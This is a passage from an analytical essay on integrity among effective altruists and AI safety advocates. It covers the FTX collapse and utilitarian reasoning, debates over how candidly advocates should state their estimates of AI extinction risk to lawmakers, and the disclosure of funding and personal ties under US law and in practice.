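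These statements were not quite absolute. In a 2017 article about harmful jobs, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised against doing serious harm for a greater good in nearly all cases, but left room for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may well think their circumstances are extraordinary.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest warning on 2 September 2022, ten weeks before the bankruptcy. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they can't define or measure it, and they disagree about what it is.

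Karnofsky then imagined that 80% of the movement's utilitarians conclude that their theory supports honesty and 20% conclude that it doesn't. He expected such a community to have noticeably low integrity, since a fifth of its members would deceive people when it suited them. Honesty also works better where it is common, so the dishonest fifth might change the calculation for everyone else. He considered the reply that people need only maximise correctly, by counting the benefits of being trusted. He broadly agreed that trustworthiness is beneficial, but doubted that anyone could persuade nearly everyone of this. This seriously limits the calculation in the previous section, which can give one careful person a reason to keep a rule, because a movement can't count on all its members to do the calculation and reach the same answer.

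Karnofsky thought that effective altruists at the time had unusually high integrity, more despite utilitarianism than because of it, and that most were "reasonable, non-fanatical human beings" whose writing was more extreme than their behaviour. One reader replied that too much moderation was the greater danger, because the wish to be liked and to live a normal life already pushes people towards it. Some months after the collapse, Karnofsky wrote that he would now make that part of the essay less reassuring.

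### What they said afterwards

The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022. In their letter, which the Prindle Institute quotes, they said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for their grants. MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund, also resigned.

MacAskill posted a thread on Twitter the next day and republished it on 12 November as *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). He wrote that if FTX's leaders had deceived people and misused their money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also wrote, "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and added, "If you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." He cited both books, Karnofsky's essay and the Centre's guiding principles as evidence that the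 movement had long opposed such reasoning.

Some philosophers doubted this. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2022) questioned how a movement that originated in utilitarianism could claim to stress common-sense moral constraints. Ord gave the best available answer in a talk three months later. Effective altruism, as he conceived it, took from utilitarianism the idea that saving ten lives matters ten times as much as saving one, but left out the claim that nothing else matters. He said that Bankman-Fried increasingly seemed to be "that most dangerous of things — a naive utilitarian". He also said that using customers' deposits would have been immoral even if the bets had paid off and every customer had got their money back.

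In the same talk, Ord asked for more attention to character. He later told 80,000 Hours that he thinks of character as a multiplier on a person's impact, mostly between −1 and +1 and perhaps reaching 3 for someone exceptionally virtuous. That range is narrow compared with the range among charities, some of which do thousands of times more good per dollar than others. But the multiplier can be negative, in which case more wealth or power increases the harm. Ord offered this as a rough model, and nobody has measured the multiplier. The model does explain why integrity matters more for a person who controls a foundation than for a volunteer.

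In *My updates after FTX*, Todd (2023) concluded that effective altruists should assume their colleagues are no more trustworthy than average. MacAskill kept largely silent until a legal investigation had ended. He then admitted in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that he had been too quick to believe that anyone on the movement's side must be honest. He also repeated that even a pure utilitarian should be extremely sceptical of reasoning that departs wildly from ordinary moral norms.

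### Whether the philosophy caused the fraud

In a Vox article, *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Matthews (2022) blamed "profound philosophical errors" for enabling the collapse. Bankman-Fried had a direct connection to effective altruism, since MacAskill met him when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and suggested that he make as much money as he could to give it away. Táíwò and Stein recount this in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* and argue more broadly that a movement so dependent on the rich risks becoming a playground for them.

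Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought effective altruists were flattering themselves by taking the blame. In *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, Yudkowsky (2022) pointed out that FTX had agreed to pay $210 million for the naming rights to an e-sports team, more than its total donations to effective altruism. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that FTX was mainly a charitable project. It is weaker evidence about the founder's motives, because a founder who hopes to give away billions later may still spend heavily on advertising now.

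Ord had two better arguments. First, Bankman-Fried grew up with utilitarianism and was committed to it before he heard of effective altruism, so he might have done the same without the movement. Second, utilitarianism didn't recommend what he did. The movement already had a lot of money, and each extra dollar would do less good than the one before, so it made no sense to stake its whole future on getting more. Ord thought the bets had negative expected value even in purely financial terms. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found it at least as plausible that pride, shame, stimulants and error explained the fraud, as they seem to in other financial scandals whose culprits had no interest in moral philosophy.

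But a theory can lead someone into an act that the theory, correctly applied, would forbid. Karnofsky had made this point in an appendix to his essay, where he wrote that spreading the goal of maximising something can be bad for that very thing. The trial, held after Ord's interview, also produced new evidence. Ellison, who had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified within utilitarianism, and that his only rule was to do whatever maximised utility. She had reason to please the prosecution, but her account matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public.

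Most likely, Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy contributed to the theft by removing a restraint, while the pressure to steal came from Alameda's losses and his fear of ruin. The philosophy can't have been a sufficient cause, since thousands of people hold similar views and don't steal.

The movement's part was different and is easier to document, because its members endorsed Bankman-Fried. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay on MacAskill's work, recounts that when Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter in 2022, he texted MacAskill to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example in its interview and later added a note withdrawing the endorsement. Ord said that effective altruism was not "off the hook", because it gave a man with unusual views an approving audience and a reputation he could use.

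### Guidance or hindsight

By 2022 the rule "act with integrity" had been in print for years, and it had not stopped Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's explanation was that Bankman-Fried "did not listen". That may be true, but people could say the same about any broken rule, so it leaves open whether this one helps people decide what to do beforehand.

Part of the trouble is the definition of integrity. In his talk, Ord described it as consistently living up to one's values, including in private. By that standard, a sincere believer in maximising utility might show integrity by robbing his customers. Ord also wanted people to live up to the values they profess, and Bankman-Fried failed that condition, because he had assured customers on Twitter that FTX never invested their deposits. The rule is clear once it refers to a particular commitment. An executive who accepts "Never touch the deposits" doesn't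 have to estimate consequences or work out whether this is the one time in ten when the bet fails.

What integrity demands is less clear when commitments conflict. Ellsberg had to break a promise of secrecy to leak the Pentagon Papers. But he soon admitted what he had done and surrendered to the authorities, whereas Bankman-Fried's plan could work only as long as his customers didn't know about it. An advocate can test a plan in advance by asking whether it would still work if the people affected found out. This test would have ruled out Bankman-Fried's plan, but it won't settle every case, because some secrets are legitimate.

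Following the visible rules is also poor evidence of integrity. When Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he funded Guarding Against Pandemics, he volunteered that his brother was heavily involved and called this a conflict of interest. The disclosure was exemplary, but his political donations came partly from customers' accounts.

The rule gave even less guidance to the people around Bankman-Fried. Ord had thought he was the kind of person who would cut corners, but not one who would take people's savings. Karnofsky had some concerns but regarded FTX as outside his responsibility because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with it. He later wished he had asked whether someone so closely associated with the movement was bad for it. Some people knew more. Tara Mac Aulay, who had left the Centre for Effective Altruism to co-found Alameda, broke with Bankman-Fried in early 2018, as did many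 colleagues. Her husband wrote in a comment under MacAskill's statement that she and the others left at least partly over Bankman-Fried's business ethics.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argued that when two firms could profit by colluding, outsiders should assume they are tempted, audit the books and demand proof that the deposits exist. These checks don't depend on judging anyone's character, so they would have worked even against a founder everybody trusted.

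No binding document contained the general rule. The Centre's guiding principles included integrity but set no penalty for a breach, so the rule remained *stated*. But Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre and 80,000 Hours, *wrote* narrower policies on donor checks, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing during its reforms after the collapse. A background check on Bankman-Fried in 2021 might still have found nothing wrong, because professional investors had examined FTX and bought shares. Calling the people who had left Alameda in 2018 would probably have been more useful.

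## Honesty about how large one thinks the risk is

On honesty, AI safety advocates disagree most about how open they should be about their own fears. Many think AI could kill everyone, but they work with officials who find the idea strange. The proposed rule is that they should tell officials and the public how large they believe the danger is. Hiding one's affiliations and candour between directors and a chief executive are separate matters.

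An advocate can break this rule without lying. Suppose an adviser privately thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will escape human control and kill most people within two decades. A senator wants her advice on a bill.

| How she falls short | What she does | What the senator wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Puts the chance at under 1% | She thinks the risk is small |
| Evasive answer | When he asks for the chance, says prediction is hard and turns to audits | She has no opinion |
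| Choosing only the arguments that sell | Talks about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons | That is her main worry |
| Calm tone | Gives the 20% figure as if it were an ordinary policy problem | Nothing urgent follows from it |

Hardly anyone defends the false statement. The argument is about the other three.

### Conjecture's charge

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI start-up Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the best-known attack on this kind of silence. It describes reasoning they had heard from many advocates. These advocates thought that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would be best but was infeasible, and that anyone who demanded it would lose credibility on feasible measures. They concluded that an advocate should be tactical about what to say, while avoiding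 outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They called it lying for personal gain because those who did it wanted influence. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Many advocates praised these policies more loudly than they voiced their private belief that, in a saner world, AGI progress would stop. Leahy and Alfour said that, as a result, people kept telling them that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to carry on.

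Leahy and Alfour's best argument is that an advocate who keeps quiet harms others by making the next one who speaks up look more extreme. They admitted that candour would hurt each speaker in the short term, so they wanted large institutions to go first. They imagined Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center jointly announcing that AGI progress should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying.

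The accusation of lying is weaker. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. He allowed exceptions for deceiving a murderer at the door, bluffing in games and answering people who pry into private lives. But he wrote that people can lie by accident, or lie consistently while being as honest as they can, because they repeat their group's stock answers. Since this definition covers honest mistakes, showing that someone lied in this sense doesn't show that they were cowardly.

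### What the critics answered

Several readers objected to the definition. One pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't tell people, so they predictably believe something false about him, but nobody would call that a lie. Silence misleads only when the listener would expect to hear the fact. This excuses someone who never discusses AI policy, but it hardly excuses an adviser whose job is to tell officials about AI's dangers.

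Another objection was that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it can pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. This seems right, so advocates could support scaling policies without breaking the rule.

Some of the accused didn't hold the belief that Conjecture attributed to them. Paul Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour had called the loudest, replied that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, usually adding that this would be costly and politically hard. Another critic thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Others did hold the belief, including a commenter who said he would press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years. A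 further reply distinguished the danger from the remedy, arguing that climate scientists had helped by saying that warming was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only the size of the risk, since people who agree on that can still disagree about a pause.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (November 2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who worked at Conjecture for about six months before moving to Washington, explain why people in government work stay quiet about the risk. Jimenez had once been as angry about this as Conjecture. In Washington she found that the idea of AI taking over takes a long time to explain and is many steps away from the policies she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to something true but more familiar, such as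 misuse by terrorists. She had also heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised extinction, but she didn't give this much weight because she already expected most people to find the idea weird. She cared about whether speaking up made good decisions more likely in the long run.

Blunt advocates can also harm their colleagues. A commenter who had interviewed policy staff for a grant evaluation described newcomers who pitch a licensing scheme to congressional aides and get basic facts wrong. The aides stay polite and laugh about it afterwards. When an established think tank proposes something similar six months later, the aides already associate the idea with fools. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. But the commenter also worried that experienced advocates were steering everyone towards familiar topics and so stopping the range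 of acceptable opinion from widening. When people keep quiet about their views, nobody can tell how many others share them.

Habryka and Jimenez both thought the charge was itself uncooperative. Jimenez said Conjecture was adversarial partly because people on the defensive reveal more of their beliefs. Habryka said Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that they would damage relations with the company. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is accurate, it damages the accusers' standing but doesn't weaken their argument. Jimenez was disappointed that so many replies dealt with the essay's tone rather than whether people should be more open.

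### Jason Matheny's answer to a senator

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023. In a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Habryka wrote that a senator had asked Matheny directly how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI, and that Matheny had said he didn't know. Habryka thought this answer misrepresented what Matheny believed.

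The official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that the question was less direct than that. The chairman, Gary Peters, mentioned "apocalyptic, scary stories" about AGI, then asked all three witnesses what risks AGI posed and how likely it was in the near future. Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, wouldn't make a prediction and urged Congress to deal with present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said AGI didn't keep him up at night, because it would bring the same problems as existing systems. Matheny, who spoke last, said, "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question." He added that some measures made sense whether AGI was near or far, such as third-party tests and controls on where large amounts of computing power go.

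This was reasonable as a statement about timing, since nobody knew when AGI would arrive. But Peters had also asked about the risks, and Matheny didn't answer that part, though he had sworn like the other witnesses to tell "the whole truth". Two witnesses had just played down the idea that AGI would bring new dangers, so a listener could easily have taken his silence for agreement.

Earlier in the hearing, Matheny had told the committee that AI posed grave security challenges for which the country was unprepared, and that it could help design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. He also wanted the government to require safeguards against AI systems misbehaving by accident. The senators learned that he feared bioweapons and cyberattacks, but not whether he thought AI might escape human control.

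Matheny's answer was evasive. Whether it was also misleading depends on what he believed. The hearing record doesn't show that, and Habryka was relying on his own impression of Matheny's views. Habryka wasn't sure whether to call the answer a lie, and said that people in the field considered Matheny one of its more open and honest members. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury, because the questioner can ask again. Peters didn't ask again, and the hearing ended soon afterwards.

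If Matheny did fear a catastrophe, he could have said that he didn't know when AGI would arrive but thought it might be extremely dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were more forthcoming at another Senate hearing that July. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* was meant to note a few remarks about extinction and related dangers, but there were so many that it became closer to a transcript. It was easier to be candid by then, because many leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had signed a public statement in May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

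### Meta-honesty

The commenter who had interviewed policy staff advised them to work out honest answers to awkward questions in advance. *Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) sets out the most demanding detailed version of the rule, which also relies on thinking ahead. It rejects two simpler rules. The first is never to say anything false, which takes quick wits and tolerant company because even replying "Fine" to "How are you?" may be untrue. The second is to say "I can neither confirm nor deny" whenever one might have something to hide. To keep this refusal from revealing anything, a person would also have to give it whenever they might have had a secret but didn't, which covers far too many questions. The second rule also fails when Nazis come to the door looking for someone, since they would treat a refusal as a confession.

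Yudkowsky's rule has two parts. Before saying something false, people should ask whether they would publicly defend it as a case in which unusually honest people should lie. They should also be completely honest about when they would lie. LessWrong's glossary entry on *Meta-Honesty* gives the example of someone who openly says they would lie to an axe-wielding murderer looking for their friend. Both parts are necessary, because a lobbyist could follow the second and still lie freely if she admitted that she would say anything to pass a bill.

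Under the rule, an adviser who wants to give the senator a falsely low estimate would have to argue in public that honest people should deceive senators to keep their influence. Senators would then stop believing her estimates, so the lie would gain her nothing. The rule is very strict about false statements but gives less guidance about silence. Zack M. Davis made a related point in the title of a 2019 reply, where he called firming up the rule against lying "less broadly useful than one might initially think". Matheny's case supports Davis's point, because nobody has shown that Matheny said anything false.

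Advocates could extend the rule to cover silence. An adviser might state on her website that she usually discusses bioweapons in short meetings but worries more about losing control of AI, and will explain why to anyone who asks. This would answer most of Conjecture's complaint without making her spend every meeting on extinction. Meta-honesty is only *stated* and binds nobody, since Yudkowsky proposed it in a personal post.

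### Safe arguments and calm voices

The adviser's website would also address the common practice of using only the arguments most likely to persuade. Many advocates who warn officials about AI-designed bioweapons do believe in that danger, but the commenter who had interviewed policy staff thought these advocates feared an AI takeover more and chose bioweapons because that risk was easier to defend. He considered this normal in politics and not a lie, but he worried that people in a position to warn the government might all decide not to. *Deep Honesty*, a post on the effective altruism forum, objects on practical grounds that capable listeners are especially likely to notice a sales pitch and have no reason to mention it, so the speaker loses them without finding out. Blunt speakers likewise don't find out when aides laugh at them afterwards, so both groups can remain confident in their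 approach.

A speaker can also mislead through tone. Jimenez observed that people in AI governance tend to say AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but they don't sound like people who think everybody might die. She suspected that officials were mentioning catastrophic risk in press releases without taking even a 10% chance of it seriously. She accepted that some audiences laugh at people who speak gravely and dismiss them. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark told Congress many useful things, but Mowshowitz thought he kept emphasising lesser concerns and trying to reassure people.

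In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people to say what they believe about AI's dangers "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He blamed embarrassment for their reluctance. Soares argued that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of an idea and respond accordingly, so he advised treating the threat as obvious and serious. He suspected that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that listeners would react badly.

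Readers also discussed whether advocates lack conviction because they are unsure how large the risk is. One doubted that this had much effect and said he knew of nobody who spoke to elected officials without conviction for that kind of reason. Another replied that speaking with conviction when the stakes feel high is very hard and that few people do it consistently. A more serious objection to Soares's advice was that advocates shouldn't act as if a belief is obvious when it isn't obvious to their audience. His advice is partly about honesty and partly about persuasion, and the two can conflict. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, or isn't sure what to think, would mislead people by sounding certain of disaster. Jimenez's standard, that listeners should come away with expectations as close to the truth as possible, is better because it rules out exaggeration as well as understatement.

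### Whether the community is unusually honest

In November 2025, an advocate wrote on LessWrong that he would be proud of the AI safety community as long as it kept high standards of integrity. Another member answered that it didn't have much integrity to be proud of. Asked to compare the community with nine other kinds of group, he said people should be warier of deception from AI safety advocates than from political parties, religions or universities. He ranked only AI companies and the US military as worse. He thought advocates are unusually capable and often judge actions by their consequences, so they plan how to change people's beliefs more deliberately than most groups do.

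Someone who had spent ten years in the community replied that he had never seen such planning. He worked for an organisation that tests its explanations of AI risk on volunteers and revises them, but it was strict about saying only what it believed. The critic said that most people drop that condition. His clearest examples were FTX and Leverage Research, a group with ties to the movement. His opponent objected that both were extreme cases.

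The ranking is one person's impression, and two notorious organisations can't establish what is routine. But the exchange does show why good intentions are a poor safeguard. Another participant thought deliberate deceit was rarer than self-deception, in which people question a claim less once they notice it is useful. An advocate who had deceived themselves in this way would pass Yudkowsky's test, which catches only statements the speaker knows to be false.

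### Alfour's essay and the deepfake campaign

Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026, after designing the Direct Institutional Plan, a lobbying programme against superintelligence run by the campaign group ControlAI. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argued that most politicians had never heard of extinction risk, so advocates mainly needed to inform them, but that most policy organisations acted as if politicians had heard the case and needed persuading. This made the organisations preoccupied with looking respectable. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians couldn't hear about superintelligence or binding rules, and had told it to stick to "current issues".

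In the argument that followed, Alfour said that some organisations had deliberately avoided mentioning extinction. One of his examples was a trends report by the UK's AI Security Institute. He suggested that the institute's staff might care mainly about that risk. This example is rather weak, because a government body reports evidence on behalf of the state and has no duty to tell readers what its employees privately fear. A critic replied that Alfour was treating everyone who did more gradual work as morally corrupt, and that he hadn't shown his own approach to be more effective.

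ControlAI itself had once campaigned on current issues. Alfour acknowledged in the essay that it started with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, to get its funding going. Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading because it exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. The campaign's page made specific claims, such as that anyone can make a deepfake from one photo or ten seconds of speech and that people use deepfakes for fraud and sexual abuse. A longer report set out the arguments.

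Habryka might have a point even if every claim on the page is true. If ControlAI would have wanted the same restrictions had deepfakes been the only danger, its campaign was an honest one about a smaller problem. Otherwise, it was using the argument because it persuaded people, which Alfour now condemns in others. Habryka believed that strict rules on AI would fail a cost-benefit test if deepfakes were the only reason for them, and Alfour invited him to make the case. Neither proved what had motivated the campaign. Any advocate can apply the same test before a meeting by asking whether they would still back the policy if the only reason for it were the one they plan to give.

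### What the briefings show

Alfour's best evidence for plain speaking is ControlAI's record with British lawmakers. Alfour reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 of them in little more than a year, and that 112 of those briefed (at most three-quarters) supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. This refutes the claim that politicians cannot hear about these subjects.

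ControlAI's campaign doesn't show that candour is harmless. ControlAI approaches politicians by cold email, and the ones who accept a briefing are probably more open to the message. If it had to write to 1,000 lawmakers to get 150 meetings, its supporters would be only 11% of those it approached. It also didn't give a comparable group of lawmakers a milder briefing, so we can't tell from its figures which approach works better. Adding one's name to a campaign is much easier than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose. A list of supporters also leaves out any politicians who listened politely and then took the speaker less seriously, which is what people in Washington feared. The counts come from Alfour, who designed the campaign.

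By September 2026, American politicians were themselves speaking plainly about AI's risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was calling colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in the AI race, described the risks as "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. An adviser who shared those fears would have much less to lose by saying so than in March 2023.

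Advocates may have helped bring this about. In 2023, Habryka thought that policy had started to change because people stopped following advice to keep quiet, but he also thought it possible that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused the change and that people would have laughed at earlier warnings. AI has advanced so much since then that the technology probably explains a large part of the change. In that case, the experts' advice to be cautious may have suited the politicians of 2021 but not those ControlAI met a few years later.

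## Disclosing ties and funding

Under the proposed disclosure rule, people who influence decisions about AI should reveal the money and relationships that might bias them. An adviser can tell a senator exactly how dangerous she thinks AI is and still leave out who pays her. Outsiders can check disclosure more easily than honesty about risk because jobs and grants, unlike private beliefs, leave records. It is harder to say how much someone has to reveal.

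### What a complete disclosure would contain

A senator whose adviser works at a think tank needs to know who employs her. If one donor pays for most of the think tank's work, he also needs to know who that donor is, because he can learn little from the think tank's name alone.

The senator also needs to know what else the funder has at stake. For Coefficient Giving, that includes the AI industry, since Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two founding donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* includes an estimate that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, with Coefficient Giving as one of the two main vehicles for giving them away. A grantee who recommends a law that would hurt Anthropic may therefore be reducing the wealth that funds future grants. Nobody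 has shown that this has softened anyone's advice, but the senator can't take the possibility into account unless he knows about the funder's stake.

The adviser's own finances also matter, especially shares or options in an AI company, which can be worth more than years of salary. Her family and close personal ties matter too. A husband who works at OpenAI gives her a financial interest in the company. A housemate or old friend there may influence her just as strongly through loyalty alone, which is harder to measure.

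Membership of a movement is the hardest tie to disclose. Effective altruism has no membership roll, and a person's involvement can range from taking the Giving What We Can pledge to attending one conference or reading a book. Many people also reject the label but keep the friends and the funding. The senator would learn more from a list of concrete links, such as grants, jobs and pledges, than from the label.

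### What US law already requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires disclosure of only some lobbying. A person counts as a lobbyist for an organisation only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying for it. Testimony to a committee doesn't count as a lobbying contact. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It then reports its lobbyists' names, the issues they worked on and how much it spent. An adviser who spends a tenth of her time talking to Senate offices isn't named in these reports.

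Filings under the act rarely name funders. A registered organisation must name any outside organisation that both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling that work. A foundation that makes a general grant and leaves the lobbying to its grantee therefore isn't named. The public version of a US charity's tax return usually omits donors' names too. Witnesses before House committees must list federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not private grants.

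The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is stricter but applies to few advocates. Someone who does political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department, unless an exemption applies. A foreign principal can be a charity as well as a government, so an American who campaigned on instructions from a London group would need legal advice. Funding from an American billionaire doesn't by itself require registration.

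Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The criminal law on conflicts of interest bars these employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or their home institution. Some also file a financial report, which the public usually can't see. Under ethics rules, federal employees should consider whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality when a matter involves a recent employer or an organisation in which they are active. Neither category includes a movement or the foundation that funds the home institution.

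Congressional fellows work in lawmakers' offices while an outside body pays them. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsor. Senate rules require an office that uses a fellow for more than four weeks to report who pays the fellow and how much. For a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government, the Senate form would list Horizon but not Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon.

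Medical research has a tighter rule. Scientists with grants from the NIH, the US government's main funder of health research, must disclose significant financial interests to their institution, which decides whether an interest could directly and significantly affect the research. Philanthropy pays for much AI safety research, and the rule doesn't cover that work unless it also receives federal health money.

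None of these written rules requires an advocate to reveal friends, housemates or membership of a movement, and the Constitution limits how far the law could go. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced threats and lost their jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors. So disclosure of a tie to effective altruism will probably have to remain voluntary.

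### From silence to asking others to hide a tie

Habryka and Jimenez spent much of *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* on this voluntary part. Jimenez listed practices in AI policy and said how she felt about each, and Habryka added his own complaints. Their remarks imply a scale from keeping quiet to getting others to help with the concealment.

| Conduct | Example | What Jimenez and Habryka thought |
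|---|---|---|
| Not volunteering a tie | The adviser discusses the bill and nobody asks about her background | Jimenez accepted it |
| Avoiding the subject | She keeps the movement out of her biography and steers conversations away from it | Jimenez accepted it if she answers direct questions honestly; Habryka wanted a strong reason |
| Denying or playing down a tie when asked | She says she barely knows a close friend from the movement | Jimenez disliked it, and Habryka called similar behaviour somewhat deceptive |
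| Asking others to hide it | She asks the friend to give the same answer | Both objected |

Jimenez thought people could deliberately keep their distance from effective altruism, provided that they were honest when asked and didn't ask anyone else to play the tie down. She first compared the tie to a romance, which people may keep private, but then noticed that people hide whom they are dating because it is personal, whereas they hide their links to effective altruism because the links might reduce their influence. This is probably the most useful distinction in the dialogue, because influence is what the senator is entitled to judge.

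She had also experienced what the bottom row describes. A few people in AI governance, none of them central to the field or based in Washington, had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and they wanted her to do the same. An honest answer from her would then have looked like a betrayal, whereas someone who conceals only their own ties leaves their friends free to tell the truth.

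Habryka worried more about what concealment does to a whole community. People who hide an alliance have a reason to hide any trouble it causes, and accusing others of conspiracy is risky, so problems can build up for a long time before outsiders hear of them. Once the alliance is exposed, its members find it very hard to convince anyone that they have stopped working together in secret. He feared a reaction like the anti-communist purges of the McCarthy era, with officials suspecting everybody because they couldn't tell who belonged to the movement.

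Habryka tied this to FTX. He said that after the biggest fraud since Enron, "you really lost your conspiracy license", and that the public now had a very good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. Bankman-Fried had also been effective in Washington, where he promoted a bill on cryptocurrency regulation, and Habryka said he couldn't distinguish those methods from the ones other effective altruists were using. Habryka said people he considered well informed had told him that FTX was less than a year from a government-backed monopoly on some kinds of trading, but he offered no documents.

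Leading effective altruists vouched for Bankman-Fried and were wrong, so outsiders have less reason to accept a private assurance that the movement's other connections are harmless. This is a better argument for disclosure than the claim that openness about ties would have exposed the fraud. Bankman-Fried advertised his links to effective altruism, and customers still didn't know the state of FTX's accounts.

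Jimenez argued that some of the stigma is undeserved, though she agreed with many of the common accusations. She thought it fair to say that the movement had conflicts of interest with AI companies, and partly fair to call its members an out-of-touch elite. She rejected the claims that they served billionaires' selfish interests or didn't care about people. Her main complaint was that journalists mention FTX but leave out the movement's good work and its long study of catastrophic risk, so readers get a false impression of a policy adviser even when the report of the adviser's ties is accurate.

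Habryka replied that an accusation being false isn't enough to justify hiding a tie. He would help someone hide one if disclosure was likely to provoke a seriously unreasonable response, and gave the examples of dissidents under the Soviet or Nazi regimes and gay people in a hostile society. A sceptical newspaper article falls well short of that. Jimenez largely conceded, and said that people in governance probably overestimate how much honesty harms them. The case for privacy is stronger now that Trump administration officials attack the movement by name, because a junior civil servant could plausibly lose her job over a tie to it. That risk would excuse her for not volunteering the tie, but not for giving a false answer to the person who hired her.

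Habryka and Jimenez discussed publishing an account of the movement's network in Washington, naming people and organisations. Habryka said he had probably agreed to keep too many secrets to write it himself, and Jimenez assumed that most of the well-known figures had done the same. Each promise of confidentiality may have been reasonable at the time, but together the promises had left the best-informed people unable to speak. Their standard has been *stated* but is still not binding on anyone.

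### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy once disclosed more than either of them asked. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017), ends with a section on relationships, which discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

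Few foundations would publish such details about their chief executive. The law did not require disclosure of the ties of friendship, family and housing, but disclosing them let any reader judge how close the two organisations were. Readers have used the disclosure ever since to criticise the grant with a precision that would have been hard to achieve without it.

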